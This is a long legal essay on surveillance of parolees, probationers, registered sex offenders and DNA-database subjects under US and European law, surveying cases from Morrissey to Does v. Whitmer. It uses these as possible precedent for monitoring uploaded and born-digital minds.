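# Heavier surveillance of parolees, immigrants, welfare recipients and registered offenders as precedent for monitoring digital minds

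## Surveillance by legal class, and minds that run on computers

Surveillance by legal class means watching a group of people more closely than everyone else because of a legal status they share. Parolees, for example, have left prison before the end of their sentences and must follow certain rules for the remainder. In California, one of those rules allows police and parole officers to search parolees, their homes and anything under their control at any hour, without a warrant or any reason to suspect a crime.

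In November 2021, two highway patrol officers stopped Jeremy Payne, a California parolee, because his car's front windows looked illegally dark. Payne told them he was on parole. They searched his pockets and his car and found a phone, which he said was not his. According to *United States v. Payne* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, an officer took hold of Payne's thumb, unlocked the phone with it and looked through his videos and map. The map led the officers to a house about twenty-five miles away, where they found fentanyl. The court held that the search of the phone was lawful.

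If a neighbour of Payne's who was not serving a sentence drove past the same officers with equally dark windows, they could stop the neighbour too, because a suspected traffic offence is reason enough. But they could not go on to search the neighbour's phone. Even after an arrest, police ordinarily need a warrant to search a phone, under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*. The Ninth Circuit held that this rule does not apply to parole searches.

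The neighbour is also protected against much smaller intrusions. In 1998 the Indianapolis police set up six roadblocks to look for drugs. They stopped 1,161 vehicles, typically for two or three minutes each, while an officer looked in from outside and a dog walked around the car. They arrested 104 motorists, about nine per cent. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless ruled the roadblocks unconstitutional, because the police were stopping people to control ordinary crime, without any reason to suspect them. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) the Court ruled 6–3 that police carry out a search in the constitutional sense when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google, even if the records cover only a short time. Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the decision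 does not ban police from getting such records.

### Status and conduct

A legal class here means a group of people whom the law singles out by a shared status, such as being on parole or a non-citizen. A surveillance tier is a level of monitoring that applies to everyone in a legal class and to nobody outside it. California's parolees are a legal class, and the standing power to search them is their tier. Airport screening is a suspicionless search, meaning officers screen passengers without suspecting them of anything, but it is not a tier because they screen anyone who flies, regardless of legal status.

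Surveillance may respond to conduct, meaning something a particular person appears to have done, or to status, meaning the class a person belongs to. In Payne's traffic stop, officers pulled him over for conduct, because of his windows, and went through his phone because of his status as a parolee.

The Ninth Circuit does require an officer to have probable cause, meaning a reasonable factual basis, to believe that the person is on active parole and that a parole condition authorises the search. Probable cause here concerns the parolee's membership of a legal class, whereas for the neighbour it would have to concern a crime. The only other constraint the court listed is that the search must not be arbitrary, capricious or harassing.

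The distinction between conduct and status is less clear in how people enter each class. Parolees and registrants (people who must report personal details to a sex offender registry) entered theirs by committing a crime, even if status alone keeps them under watch. Non-citizens and welfare recipients need not have done anything wrong, and people were born into some historical classes. A court that justifies close surveillance as a consequence of a conviction gives a reason that applies to parolees and registrants but does not obviously apply to the others.

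### The legal tests

Most of the American law on this subject comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars "unreasonable searches and seizures". Judges decide what is reasonable by weighing how far a search intrudes on a person's privacy against how much the government needs it for a legitimate purpose. Courts ordinarily reject searches of people whom officers have no individual reason to suspect, but in *Samson v. California* (2006) the US Supreme Court used this general weighing to uphold such searches of parolees in California.

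Courts weigh a person's privacy interest by asking whether the person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice John Marshall Harlan formulated this test in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on a public telephone booth (excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*). The person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable.

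A known difficulty with the first part is that a government could lower people's expectations simply by warning them. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in a passage that Justice John Paul Stevens later quoted in his dissent from the Court's parole ruling. If officials announced on national television that they would enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home, and their actual expectations would then be no guide to what the Constitution protects. The difficulty matters for any class whose members are told on the day they join that they will be monitored.

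Under the special needs doctrine, which comes from a separate line of cases, the state may search without a warrant or probable cause when its purpose goes beyond ordinary crime control and the usual requirements would be impracticable. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987) lists schools, government offices and regulated industries among the settings where the doctrine applies, and adds probation, a sentence that an offender serves under supervision in the community. The Court reasoned that supervising probationers permits an intrusion on privacy "that would not be constitutional if applied to the public at large". This comes close to defining a lawful surveillance tier, though the Court added that the permissible intrusion is "not unlimited".

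The main limit on the doctrine is purpose, and the Indianapolis roadblocks violated that limit. The city argued that its officers also checked licences and looked for drunk drivers, which are acceptable reasons for a checkpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that police could then justify a roadblock for almost any purpose by adding a licence check, so judges must identify the primary purpose of the whole programme. The justices left room for emergencies, such as a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, but said that the gravity of a problem cannot alone decide whether a roadblock is lawful. Under this doctrine, anyone proposing to watch a new class of people would therefore need to say why, and "these people may commit crimes" would be a weak answer. The parole ruling shows that the same answer can carry weight under the general test.

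The Fourth Amendment concerns how intrusive a search is. Equal protection concerns why the state picked these people. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws", and courts apply it at three levels of strictness, depending on how the state has drawn the line:

| Level of scrutiny | Typical classifications | What the classification needs |
|---|---|---|
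| Rational basis | Age, wealth, criminal record | A rational connection to a legitimate interest |
| Intermediate | Sex, birth outside marriage | A substantial connection to an important interest |
| Strict | Race, national origin | A close fit to a compelling interest |

Governments usually win at the lowest level and lose at the highest, so the outcome often depends on which level a court picks. Justice Robert Jackson defended the whole doctrine on practical grounds in a 1949 opinion, writing that officials who can place a burden on just a few people escape the political anger they would face if they placed it on many. Surveillance tiers fit his description fairly well, particularly where members of the class cannot vote.

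European judges instead apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives "everyone" a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A government that interferes with this right must show that it acted under a law, that it pursued a legitimate aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and that the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, which means the interference must go no further than the aim requires. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some latitude in judging necessity, which it calls the margin of appreciation.

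The court applied the test to a class of people in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). British police were indefinitely keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people suspected but not convicted of offences. The judges found a violation of Article 8, and objected in particular to a blanket policy that applied regardless of the seriousness of the suspected offence or the age of the suspect. Article 8 has a lower threshold than American law, which requires a plaintiff to first establish that a search took place. Most of the argument under Article 8 is about justification, which tends to leave a rule that treats a whole class alike open to challenge.

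### Uploads and born-digital minds

A surveillance tier defined by substrate, the physical material a mind runs on, would cover every mind that runs on computer hardware and exempt those that run in brains. The idea presupposes that computers could support minds, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) believe they could in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They also want society to be able to monitor any hardware capable of housing a digital mind. Under such a tier, an upload, a digital mind made by copying the working structure of a particular human brain, could lose protections she had as a human. A woman whom police could not search without cause on Monday might wake on a server under surveillance on Tuesday, with the same memories and the same expectation of privacy, having done nothing except change hardware. She could say exactly what she had given up, and someone could at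 least have asked for her agreement beforehand. A born-digital mind, which was never a biological human, would have no earlier position to compare. It would be monitored from the start of its existence, so nobody could have asked for its agreement first, and it might never form the actual expectation of privacy that Harlan's test requires.

No legal system recognises digital persons of either kind today, and nobody has yet made an upload. The constitutional texts were written for human beings. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", the Fourteenth "any person", and Article 8 "everyone". A digital mind would have to fall within those words, or legislators would have to write new ones, before it could bring any of the claims described above. Until then, if police examined a computer with a mind running on it, presumably only the computer's owner would have a right to object. Comparing digital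 minds with parolees or non-citizens therefore assumes that digital minds already have enough legal standing to complain of unequal treatment.

### Five questions for comparing the classes

The classes differ in many details, so this section compares them on five questions: how a person enters the class, what justifies the surveillance, whether anyone assesses the individual, how a person leaves, and who reviews the programme. Californian parole illustrates each question.

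People have varying degrees of choice about entering a legal class. When the Supreme Court considered California's parole searches in 2006, state law required prisoners to "agree in writing" to them before release. Under section 3067 of the current California Penal Code, officials have the same search power but simply notify the prisoner. Other people enter a class by crossing a border or applying for a benefit, which may involve more or less choice, and a person born into a class has none.

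The justification matters because it determines which legal test a government can hope to pass and gives critics something to check. In the probation case, the U.S. Supreme Court named the offender's rehabilitation and the community's safety as aims. It also gave weight to the probation officer's duty to consider the probationer's welfare, which an ordinary police officer does not have. A programme that began as help and turned into policing would lose part of its original defence.

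Individual assessment means judging a person's own risk rather than the average risk of their class. Wisconsin's rules in the probation case required some individual assessment, since an officer needed a supervisor's approval and "reasonable grounds" to expect contraband in the particular home. California's parole condition requires no such assessment. Parole does not seem to require a blanket search power, since the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), in its *United States v. Estrella* brief, counted thirty-five states that do not permit police to search parolees without suspicion.

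A person might leave a surveillance tier by completing a sentence, naturalising or petitioning successfully. For Californian parolees, supervision ends by a set date, and the notice required by the California Penal Code must state the longest it can last. Heavy monitoring with a known end is a different burden from lighter monitoring for life. An upload whose original brain no longer exists would have no obvious way back to the unmonitored class.

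Judges, legislators, auditors or an independent inspector can review surveillance, but what they see depends partly on how cases reach them. Payne, the parolee in the 2006 Supreme Court case and the Wisconsin probationer all reached the appeal courts because officers had found drugs or a gun and prosecutors had used the evidence. A parolee who is searched and released has no evidence to suppress and little reason to hire a lawyer, so judges who learn about a programme through criminal appeals mostly see the searches that found something. In the Indianapolis case, by contrast, two motorists sued on behalf of everyone the police had stopped or might stop, and the justices had figures for all 1,161 vehicles stopped, including the nine in ten that yielded no arrest.

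## Court rulings on parolees and probationers

The law behind the search of Payne's phone developed from four Supreme Court decisions between 1972 and 2006. Parolees won the first, which was about hearings, not searches.

An Iowa man named Morrissey pleaded guilty to writing false cheques in 1967 and received a sentence of up to seven years. The state paroled him the following year. Seven months later his parole officer had him arrested, and reported that he had bought a car and obtained credit under an assumed name and had not said where he was living. The parole board revoked his parole after reading the report. Morrissey said he had not been given a hearing first. A federal appeals court ruled that he had no right to one, reasoning that a parolee is still in custody, serving his sentence outside the prison.

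The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices, two more agreed with the result, and one dissented in part. Burger accepted that a parolee's liberty is conditional, but he noted that a parolee can hold a job and live with his family, and called his situation "very different from that of confinement in a prison". Before taking that liberty away, a state must tell the parolee what he is accused of, show him the evidence, and let him call witnesses before a neutral body. Burger also described parole as "an established variation on imprisonment", and wrote that a conviction justifies extensive restrictions. Judges on both sides of the later search cases have drawn on his opinion.

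### From probation officers to police

In 1983 a police detective told a Wisconsin probation supervisor that there were, or might be, guns in the apartment of a probationer named Joseph Griffin. Probation officers searched it without a warrant and found a handgun, and Griffin received a two-year sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search in 1987 by five votes to four, under the special needs doctrine. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, placed probation on a "continuum of possible punishments" that runs from solitary confinement to a few hours of community service. He wrote that probation rests on the assumption that an offender is more likely than other citizens to break the law. He argued that if officers needed probable cause, a probationer could feel safe as long as he hid any wrongdoing well. He also cited research suggesting that closer supervision reduces reoffending.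 Researchers later tested that claim in randomised trials.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed in his dissent that probation officers could act on less than probable cause, but he wanted a judge to approve home searches. The supervisor had waited two or three hours before setting out, which was plenty of time to get a warrant. He was not sure who had telephoned him, and the officer he thought had called did not remember doing so. Blackmun also doubted that the power to search without a judge's approval would help probation officers win probationers' trust.

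Griffin's case left probationers with two protections. A probation officer, who was supposed to consider their welfare, carried out the search, and that officer needed reasonable grounds. In 2001 the Court dropped the need for a probation officer, and in 2006 it dropped the need for reasonable grounds, but only for parolees.

Mark Knights had been on probation in California for three days when someone set fire to a power company's transformer, causing an estimated $1.5 million in damage. A sheriff's detective already suspected Knights, whose electricity the company had cut off. While watching Knights's apartment, the detective saw a friend of Knights leave with what looked like pipe bombs. The detective searched the apartment without a warrant, relying on a search condition in Knights's probation order, and found a detonation cord and ammunition. The lower courts excluded the evidence because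 the detective was investigating a crime and had no part in supervising Knights.

In *United States v. Knights* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a detective's warrantless search of a probationer's apartment. The justices weighed Knights's privacy against the government's interests rather than applying the "special needs" exception, so they saw no reason to examine the detective's purpose. Knights had signed a probation condition permitting searches, which "significantly diminished" the privacy he could reasonably expect. Because the detective had reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, the justices did not decide whether police could have searched without any suspicion.

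The U.S. Supreme Court considered that question in 2006. A police officer in San Bruno, California, had stopped a parolee named Donald Samson, believing there was a warrant for his arrest. Samson said there was not, and the police radio confirmed it. The officer searched him anyway, solely because he was on parole, and found methamphetamine in a cigarette box. Samson was sentenced to seven years in prison. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment requires searches to be reasonable, and that a reasonable search usually, but not always, requires suspicion of the individual.

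Thomas gave a good deal of weight to reoffending among California's more than 130,000 parolees, whose recidivism rate he put at 68 to 70 per cent. One of his two sources found that 70 per cent reoffended within eighteen months. The other found that 68 per cent went back to prison, but only 13 per cent for a new felony and 55 per cent for violating parole, which could mean travelling more than fifty miles without permission. Some of those violations were probably also crimes. Burger had noted in 1972 that officials often prefer revoking parole to bringing a new prosecution, because they need to prove less. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the dissent, pointed out that California's courts had approved suspicionless searches before anyone compiled these figures, so the figures could hardly show that the searches were working.

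### The custody continuum

Thomas put parolees on Scalia's continuum, closer to prisoners than probationers are. A parolee in California remained in the legal custody of the corrections department and had to take drug tests, stay away from gang members and report a change of job within seventy-two hours. Thomas concluded that parolees have "severely diminished expectations of privacy by virtue of their status alone". Because Samson had also signed a form accepting searches, Thomas found that he had no expectation of privacy that society would recognise as legitimate.

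The continuum has some intuitive appeal. The state could have kept Samson in a cell, where guards may search him whenever they like, so it seems odd for him to object to a search on the street. Stevens thought this confused punishment with prison security. In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), the Supreme Court had denied prisoners any Fourth Amendment privacy in their cells because guards have to keep a prison secure, not because losing privacy is part of the punishment. That reason does not apply to a parolee on the street. Thomas replied that the majority had not equated parolees with prisoners, and that if it had, *Hudson* alone would have decided the case. That seems right, but the continuum still ranks punishments by severity without explaining why privacy should shrink at the same rate.

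In *An Unprecedented Curtailment of Liberty*, Ostrove (2006) quotes the California Supreme Court's observation that, apart from the conditions of parole, a parolee lives among free people and is one of them.

State judges may interpret their own constitutions as more protective than the federal one, and Iowa's did so in 2010 in the case of James Ochoa, a parolee. A police officer checking a motel in Bettendorf learned that Ochoa, a guest there, was on parole and asked to search his room. Ochoa refused but said the officer was going to search anyway, and the officer confirmed that he was. The officer found a crack pipe and cocaine, and later testified that he had not suspected Ochoa of anything in particular.

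In *State v. Ochoa* (2010), the Iowa Supreme Court held that the search violated the state constitution, whose wording on searches is nearly identical to the Fourth Amendment's. Justice Brent Appel compared the power Iowa claimed to eighteenth-century general warrants, which let officials search wherever they liked. Suspicion normally limits how far a search goes as well as whether it happens. Without a suspicion requirement, police could read the diaries of someone on parole for an alcohol offence. Appel also rejected the continuum because a parolee's home is nothing like a cell and looks like anyone else's.

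The Iowa ruling relies heavily on the protection of the home, whereas Samson was searched on a street, so the two decisions conflict a little less than they appear to. Still, Appel rejected the federal holding outright. He found two other state supreme courts, in Minnesota and Tennessee, that had considered departing from it, and both had followed it.

### Consent as a condition of release

A government can defend a parole search without relying on the continuum by arguing that the parolee agreed to it. Knights and Samson had both signed search conditions, but the justices decided both cases on other grounds and did not rule on this argument. Stevens dismissed it as "sophistry", since a Californian prisoner could not refuse suspicionless searches whether he stayed in prison or left on parole.

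Iowa's judges considered consent in a case from the same motel. Bettendorf police visited it several times a day and checked every number plate in the car park to find parolees and probationers. In 2009 this led them to Isaac Baldon. They found nothing in his room, then took his keys and found marijuana in his car. His parole officer testified that the search rested entirely on Baldon's parole agreement. The state had ordered that he not be released until he signed it.

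In *State v. Baldon* (2013), the Iowa Supreme Court held that a parolee's signature on his parole agreement was not consent to be searched. The judges contrasted Baldon with an aeronautical engineer who had let the US Navy inspect his accounts in return for a contract. People can sign away protection against searches, and the engineer did so to win business he was free to turn down, but a parolee has no comparable power to bargain. The judges were also concerned about people who live with parolees, and cited an Arkansas case in which a parole officer obtained consent from a parolee's sister before the parolee was released.

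Other courts disagree, particularly about probation. Judges in Illinois, Georgia, Virginia and several other states treat a signed probation condition as valid consent, because the offender accepted it to stay out of prison. Massachusetts judges consider the threat of prison too coercive for such consent to be valid. The Arkansas courts accept advance consent from parolees too, but they justify it by the special needs of parole, which suggests that the signature is not enough by itself. It is hard to see how it could be enough if the state would search everyone in the class whether or not they signed, because the form would then only notify them of the rule without giving them a choice.

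In *State of Iowa v. Donald Joseph King* (2015), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a parole officer's warrantless search of a parolee's home under the special needs doctrine. Iowa law is now fairly close to federal law as it stood in 1987, and gives the officer who supervises a parolee more latitude than the police.

### DNA databases

DNA collection shows how a measure that judges accept for convicts can reach other people. In 2000 Congress required people convicted of certain federal crimes to give a DNA sample, even if they had left federal prison and were on supervised release. Laboratories reduce each sample to a profile, a set of numbers that identifies a person, and police compare the stored profiles with DNA from crime scenes.

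Thomas Kincade, who had served a sentence for armed bank robbery, refused to give blood in 2002. In *United States v. Kincade* (2004), the Ninth Circuit ruled against him by six votes to five. Five of the six judges in the majority applied the balancing test from Knights's case and decided that officials did not need to suspect Kincade of a new crime to take his blood. The sixth relied on the special needs doctrine.

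Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent objected mainly to how long the government would keep and use Kincade's DNA profile. Drawing blood takes a minute, and Kincade had less privacy than other people when officials asked for it. But the government would go on checking his profile against new crimes long after his supervision had ended and he had regained the privacy of an ordinary citizen. Kozinski also expected the database to grow. Each expansion would help solve crimes and the public would get used to it, which would make the next group easier to add.

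DNA collection grew, as he had predicted. Congress extended it to all federal felonies later that year, and by early 2006 it had authorised samples from people under arrest and non-citizens in detention. Many states also passed laws allowing collection from people under arrest. Officers in Maryland used that state's law to swab Alonzo King's cheek in 2009 after arresting him for threatening people with a shotgun. His profile matched evidence from an unsolved 2003 rape, and a court sentenced him to life in prison.

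The US Supreme Court upheld the DNA swab in *Maryland v. King* (2013) by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy treated it as part of booking a suspect, like taking fingerprints, and stressed that King's arrest was for a serious offence. DNA collection had thus spread from convicts to arrestees, but it needed a new justification because King had not yet been convicted when officers took the sample.

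Scalia, who had written the 1987 probation ruling and joined the majority against Samson, dissented. He believed the swab was meant to solve crimes rather than identify King, since police already knew who he was and the match took about four months to arrive. In his view, solving crimes had never justified searching people without suspicion, though he presumably regarded parolees as an exception. He also observed that Maryland could take DNA from anyone it convicted, so sampling at arrest would make a lasting difference only to people who were later acquitted. This is a strong objection to the law as a crime-fighting measure, although Maryland had to destroy samples when no conviction followed.

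European judges had already faced a broader version of the problem in *S. and Marper*, the 2008 case about British police keeping the DNA of people who had not been convicted. S. was eleven when police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped the harassment case against Michael Marper. All seventeen judges found a violation of the right to private life. They were particularly concerned about stigma, because the police were treating people entitled to the presumption of innocence like convicts.

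The European court later applied similar reasoning to a convicted drink-driver. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), it ruled against the indefinite retention of his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph, because the police had not considered how serious his offence was and he had no real way to seek a review. The judges asked whether the authorities still had a good enough reason to keep the data, which was close to Kozinski's question, while American courts have mostly asked whether officials acted reasonably when they took the sample.

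### Phones and computers

Courts developed the parole rules for searches of pockets, cars and homes. A phone may contain more about a person than all of those together, but the Ninth Circuit applied the same rules to Payne's phone in 2024. Arkansas had gone further some years earlier, letting police search a parolee's computer without cause for pornography that was legal to own, according to Lynch's *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Fourth Amendment Right* (2008).

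California's Supreme Court has been more careful with conditions that a judge chooses for a particular offender. Under the state's test, as summarised in *Knights*, a probation condition is invalid if it has no connection to the crime, concerns conduct that is legal in itself, and is not reasonably related to future offending. In *In re Ricardo P.* (2019), the court used this test to strike down a condition that let officers search a teenage burglar's electronic devices at any time. Nothing suggested that he had used a device in the burglaries. The juvenile court had imposed the condition because it thought young people tend to boast online about using marijuana, and the California Supreme Court found the intrusion out of proportion to that concern.

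In 2026, *Chatrie* held that obtaining phone location history counts as a search, but the ruling will probably do little for parolees. In Samson's case, the officer had plainly searched him, and the justices considered only whether the search was reasonable. *Chatrie* may widen the gap between parolees and other people by strengthening everyone else's protection.

### A conviction and an end date

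Nearly every argument for searching parolees begins with a conviction. Burger based the state's power over Morrissey on a finding of guilt, and Scalia's continuum consists of punishments, so it does not include anyone whom no court has punished. Even the assumption that parolees are more likely to offend is about people who have offended before. Stevens warned that a high crime rate cannot justify searches by itself, because the Fourth Amendment would then have lapsed long ago. A government would have to replace most of this reasoning to search unconvicted people on the same terms, as Kennedy did when he relied on booking procedures in King's case.

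The other limit is that supervision ends, though it can last many years. Burger mentioned a man who had his parole revoked after eight years, with fifteen years of his original term left. He also noted that parolees who return to prison usually get no credit for time spent on parole, so a violation can push the end date back. The continuum no longer applies once the sentence is over, so states that track sex offenders by GPS after that point need a different justification.

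## Court rulings on registered sex offenders

For registrants who have finished their sentences, American states have usually argued that registration is not a punishment. This matters because the US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. If registration is civil regulation, a legislature can impose it on people whose convictions are decades old.

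Alaska passed a law in 1994 requiring sex offenders to register. Those in prison had to register within the thirty days before their release, and the law also applied to those already released. Offenders with a single, less serious conviction had to confirm their details every year for fifteen years, while those with an aggravated conviction, or with two or more sex offense convictions, had to do so every three months for life. The state put registrants' names, photographs, addresses and workplaces on the internet.

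A man who sued as John Doe I had sexually abused his daughter and left prison in 1990. He had completed a treatment programme, and a court later gave him custody of a minor daughter because it considered him rehabilitated. The new law still required him to report four times a year for life.

### Regulation or punishment

In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Alaska's sex offender registration law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for five of the six, first found that Alaska's legislators had meant to protect the public. The challengers could then win only with "the clearest proof" that the law was punitive in practice. Kennedy looked for that proof using five factors from a 1963 case about men who lost their citizenship for leaving the country to avoid the draft.

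Kennedy first addressed the challengers' argument that the website resembled colonial shaming, when officials made offenders stand in public or wear a letter on their clothes. He rejected the comparison because colonial officials humiliated offenders face to face, whereas the website gave visitors accurate information, most of it already public. He thought using the website was more like visiting an archive of criminal records.

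Kennedy next considered whether the law restrained people. The Ninth Circuit had likened registration to probation. *Court upholds validity of sex offender registry laws*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, recounts that Kennedy disagreed because registrants could move or change jobs freely, provided they told the state afterwards. He added that Alaska did not make them report changes in person. He also saw no evidence that the website had caused anyone to lose a home or job that they would not have lost anyway through a routine background check.

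Kennedy accepted that a registry might deter crime, which is a traditional aim of punishment, but he reasoned that many ordinary regulations might do the same. The Ninth Circuit had also considered the requirement retributive because Alaska based how long offenders had to register on the seriousness of their crime, but Kennedy thought seriousness was a reasonable guide to future danger.

He gave most weight to whether the law was rationally connected to a purpose other than punishment. Warning the public was such a purpose, and the law did not have to fit it closely.

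The Court still had to decide whether the law was excessive, since Alaska registered everyone in the class without checking whether each person was still dangerous. Kennedy wrote that the risk of reoffending among sex offenders was "frightening and high", and that a legislature could therefore deal with them as a class.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, proposed a simpler test: a sanction is punishment if a state imposes it on everyone who commits a particular crime and on nobody else, and if it severely impairs their liberty. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, whose dissent Justice Stephen Breyer joined, pointed to John Doe I, who could not shorten his registration period even with clear proof that he had reformed. Even Justice David Souter, who cast the sixth vote for Alaska, thought the evidence on each side was about equal, and he sided with the state because courts presume that statutes are constitutional.

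### Registration by conviction alone

The Court decided *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003) on the same day, this time unanimously. A registrant argued that Connecticut's website implied he was dangerous and that the state owed him a hearing to show he was not. The website carried a notice that officials had not considered whether any person listed was currently dangerous.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a hearing on the man's dangerousness would serve no purpose, because only the conviction mattered under Connecticut's law, and the man had already had a chance to contest it at his criminal trial.

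This reasoning is sound on its own terms, but it has the odd consequence that a legislature can avoid individual assessment by registering more people. A state that registers only dangerous offenders has to give each of them a chance to argue that he is not dangerous, while a state that registers all offenders can skip the hearings. Rehnquist left open the possibility that a rule covering all offenders is itself unconstitutional, apart from the lack of a hearing, and registrants in Michigan made that argument about twenty years later.

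### Where "frightening and high" came from

Kennedy was quoting his own opinion from a year earlier in *McKune v. Lile* (2002), a case about a treatment programme in a Kansas prison. He had written there that the reoffending rate among untreated sex offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%", citing a 1988 manual for prison therapists published by the US Justice Department.

In their 2015 article *"Frightening and High"*, Ira Ellman, a law professor, and Tara Ellman traced the citation. The manual had taken the figure from a 1986 article in the popular magazine *Psychology Today*, whose lead author was a counsellor in an Oregon prison treatment programme. The magazine article gave the figure in a single sentence, without data or a reference. Other judges later repeated Kennedy's phrase in dozens of opinions.

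The original claim was also narrower than the one Kennedy made in the Alaska case. The manual gave a reoffending rate of about 15 per cent for treated offenders, and John Doe I had completed treatment.

Later research points to much lower rates. The Justice Department followed sex offenders released from prisons in fifteen states in 1994 and found that police arrested 5.3 per cent of them for another sex crime within three years. Karl Hanson and colleagues combined records on 7,740 offenders in 2014. Of those a standard test rated high-risk, 22 per cent reoffended sexually within five years of release. Among people with the same rating who had gone ten years without a new sex offence, 4.2 per cent reoffended over the next five years. The true rates are higher by an unknown amount, because many victims never report sexual crimes. But the decline over time is hard to reconcile with lifetime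 registration without review.

### Michigan's registry

Michigan's law became much harsher than the one Kennedy had considered. In 2006 the legislature barred most registrants from living, working or loitering within 1,000 feet of a school. In 2011 it sorted registrants into three tiers by offence, required many to register for life, and made them report in person soon after any of a long list of changes. The legislature applied these rules to people with old convictions.

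Six registrants sued, and in *Does v. Snyder* (2016) the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, ruled for them. Judge Alice Batchelder applied the five factors Kennedy had used and reached the opposite result. She wrote that the school zones resembled banishment, and included a map showing how much of Grand Rapids they covered. She compared reporting in person under threat of prison to parole. The website displayed each registrant's tier, which readers might take as a finding of how dangerous he was, although nobody had made such a finding. She also found that Michigan had offered little evidence that these measures protected the public.

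Batchelder wrote that the law treated registrants as "moral lepers" because of a past conviction. Michigan Public's *Michigan's sex offender registry needs reform, U.S. Supreme Court decides* (2017) explains that the Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal, which left her ruling in force. The headline overstates the Court's action, since declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision.

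*Sex Offender Registration After Does v. Snyder*, a State Appellate Defender Office guide for Michigan defence lawyers, attributes part of the case's success to registrants having brought it as a civil suit. Most of the parole search cases, by contrast, began as criminal prosecutions.

Michigan passed a new law in 2021 that dropped the school zones but kept the tiers, the public website and most of the reporting requirements. A later Sixth Circuit opinion, *Does et al. v. Michigan State Police et al* (Moore, 2026), describes what the law requires. Registrants report in person once, twice or four times a year, depending on their tier. Most pay $50 a year for ten years. They must report a new home or job within three business days and give at least twenty-one days' notice before going abroad for more than a week. Wilful failure to comply is a crime.

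The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan and other lawyers challenged the new law in February 2022 in *Does v. Whitmer*, on behalf of everyone on the registry. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* (2024), which runs to 115 pages, Judge Mark Goldsmith found for the registrants on some claims and for the state on others. He settled further points and entered judgment in March 2025. At the end of that year lawyers filed the same court's *Class Action Notice* (2025), a plain-language guide for registrants, from which most of this table comes:

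| What registrants challenged | District court's ruling | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the law to people whose offences predate July 2011 | Unconstitutional | State appealed; ruling on hold |
| Procedures for registering people convicted outside Michigan | Unconstitutional | State appealed; ruling on hold |
| Registering people for crimes that were not sexual | Unconstitutional | Final |
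| Having to report email addresses and internet identifiers | Unconstitutional | Final |
| Having to sign a form claiming to understand the law | Unconstitutional | Final |
| Reporting rules too vague to follow | Unconstitutional in part | Registrants appealed in part |
| Long or lifetime registration with no individual review | Upheld | Registrants appealed |
| Letting only some registrants petition for removal | Upheld | Registrants appealed |
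| Having to disclose personal information at all, as compelled speech | Upheld | Final |

The complaint about vagueness was substantive. The notice has to explain that a registrant must report a car he borrows to drive to work, even if he drives it only once, but not one he only sits in to play music. He can shovel a neighbour's pavement for free without telling the police, but he must tell them if he does unpaid work for an organisation.

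According to the ACLU of Michigan's *What You Need to Know about DOES III*, the Sixth Circuit granted a stay on 27 June 2025, so people with pre-2011 offences had to keep registering during the appeals. The ACLU also says that Goldsmith rejected the plaintiffs' claims about review. Registrants in the lowest tier may petition for removal after ten years, but most in the upper two tiers may not. The plaintiffs argued that people in the upper tiers were at least as likely to become rehabilitated. They proved that the law was punitive, but Goldsmith held that neither due process nor equal protection entitled registrants to an individual assessment of whether they still needed monitoring, and that the state could let only some of them petition.

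The Sixth Circuit's *Oral Argument Calendar* (2026) listed the appeals for 21 July 2026, but the court does not appear to have decided them by early December. On 13 November the same three judges decided a companion case, in which registrants claimed that each compulsory visit to a police station was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. Judge Moore rejected the claim. An earlier Sixth Circuit ruling had reasoned that a duty to report is not a seizure if people remain free to travel and need no permission. Kennedy made much the same point about Alaska.

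### Michigan's own Supreme Court

In 2021 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the state's 2011 law was an unconstitutional retroactive punishment. In December 2025 it moved ahead of the federal case, holding in *People v. Kardasz* that the 2021 law was also punishment for everyone on the registry. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Justices Waive Away Arguments Against Sex-Offender Law* (2025) quotes the majority's view that the law "approximates the traditional punishments of shaming and parole". The court nevertheless declined to call it cruel or unusual. The Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Post-Kardasz challenges to Michigan's sex offender registry* (2026) describes the ruling as a welcome stepping stone that regrettably went no further.

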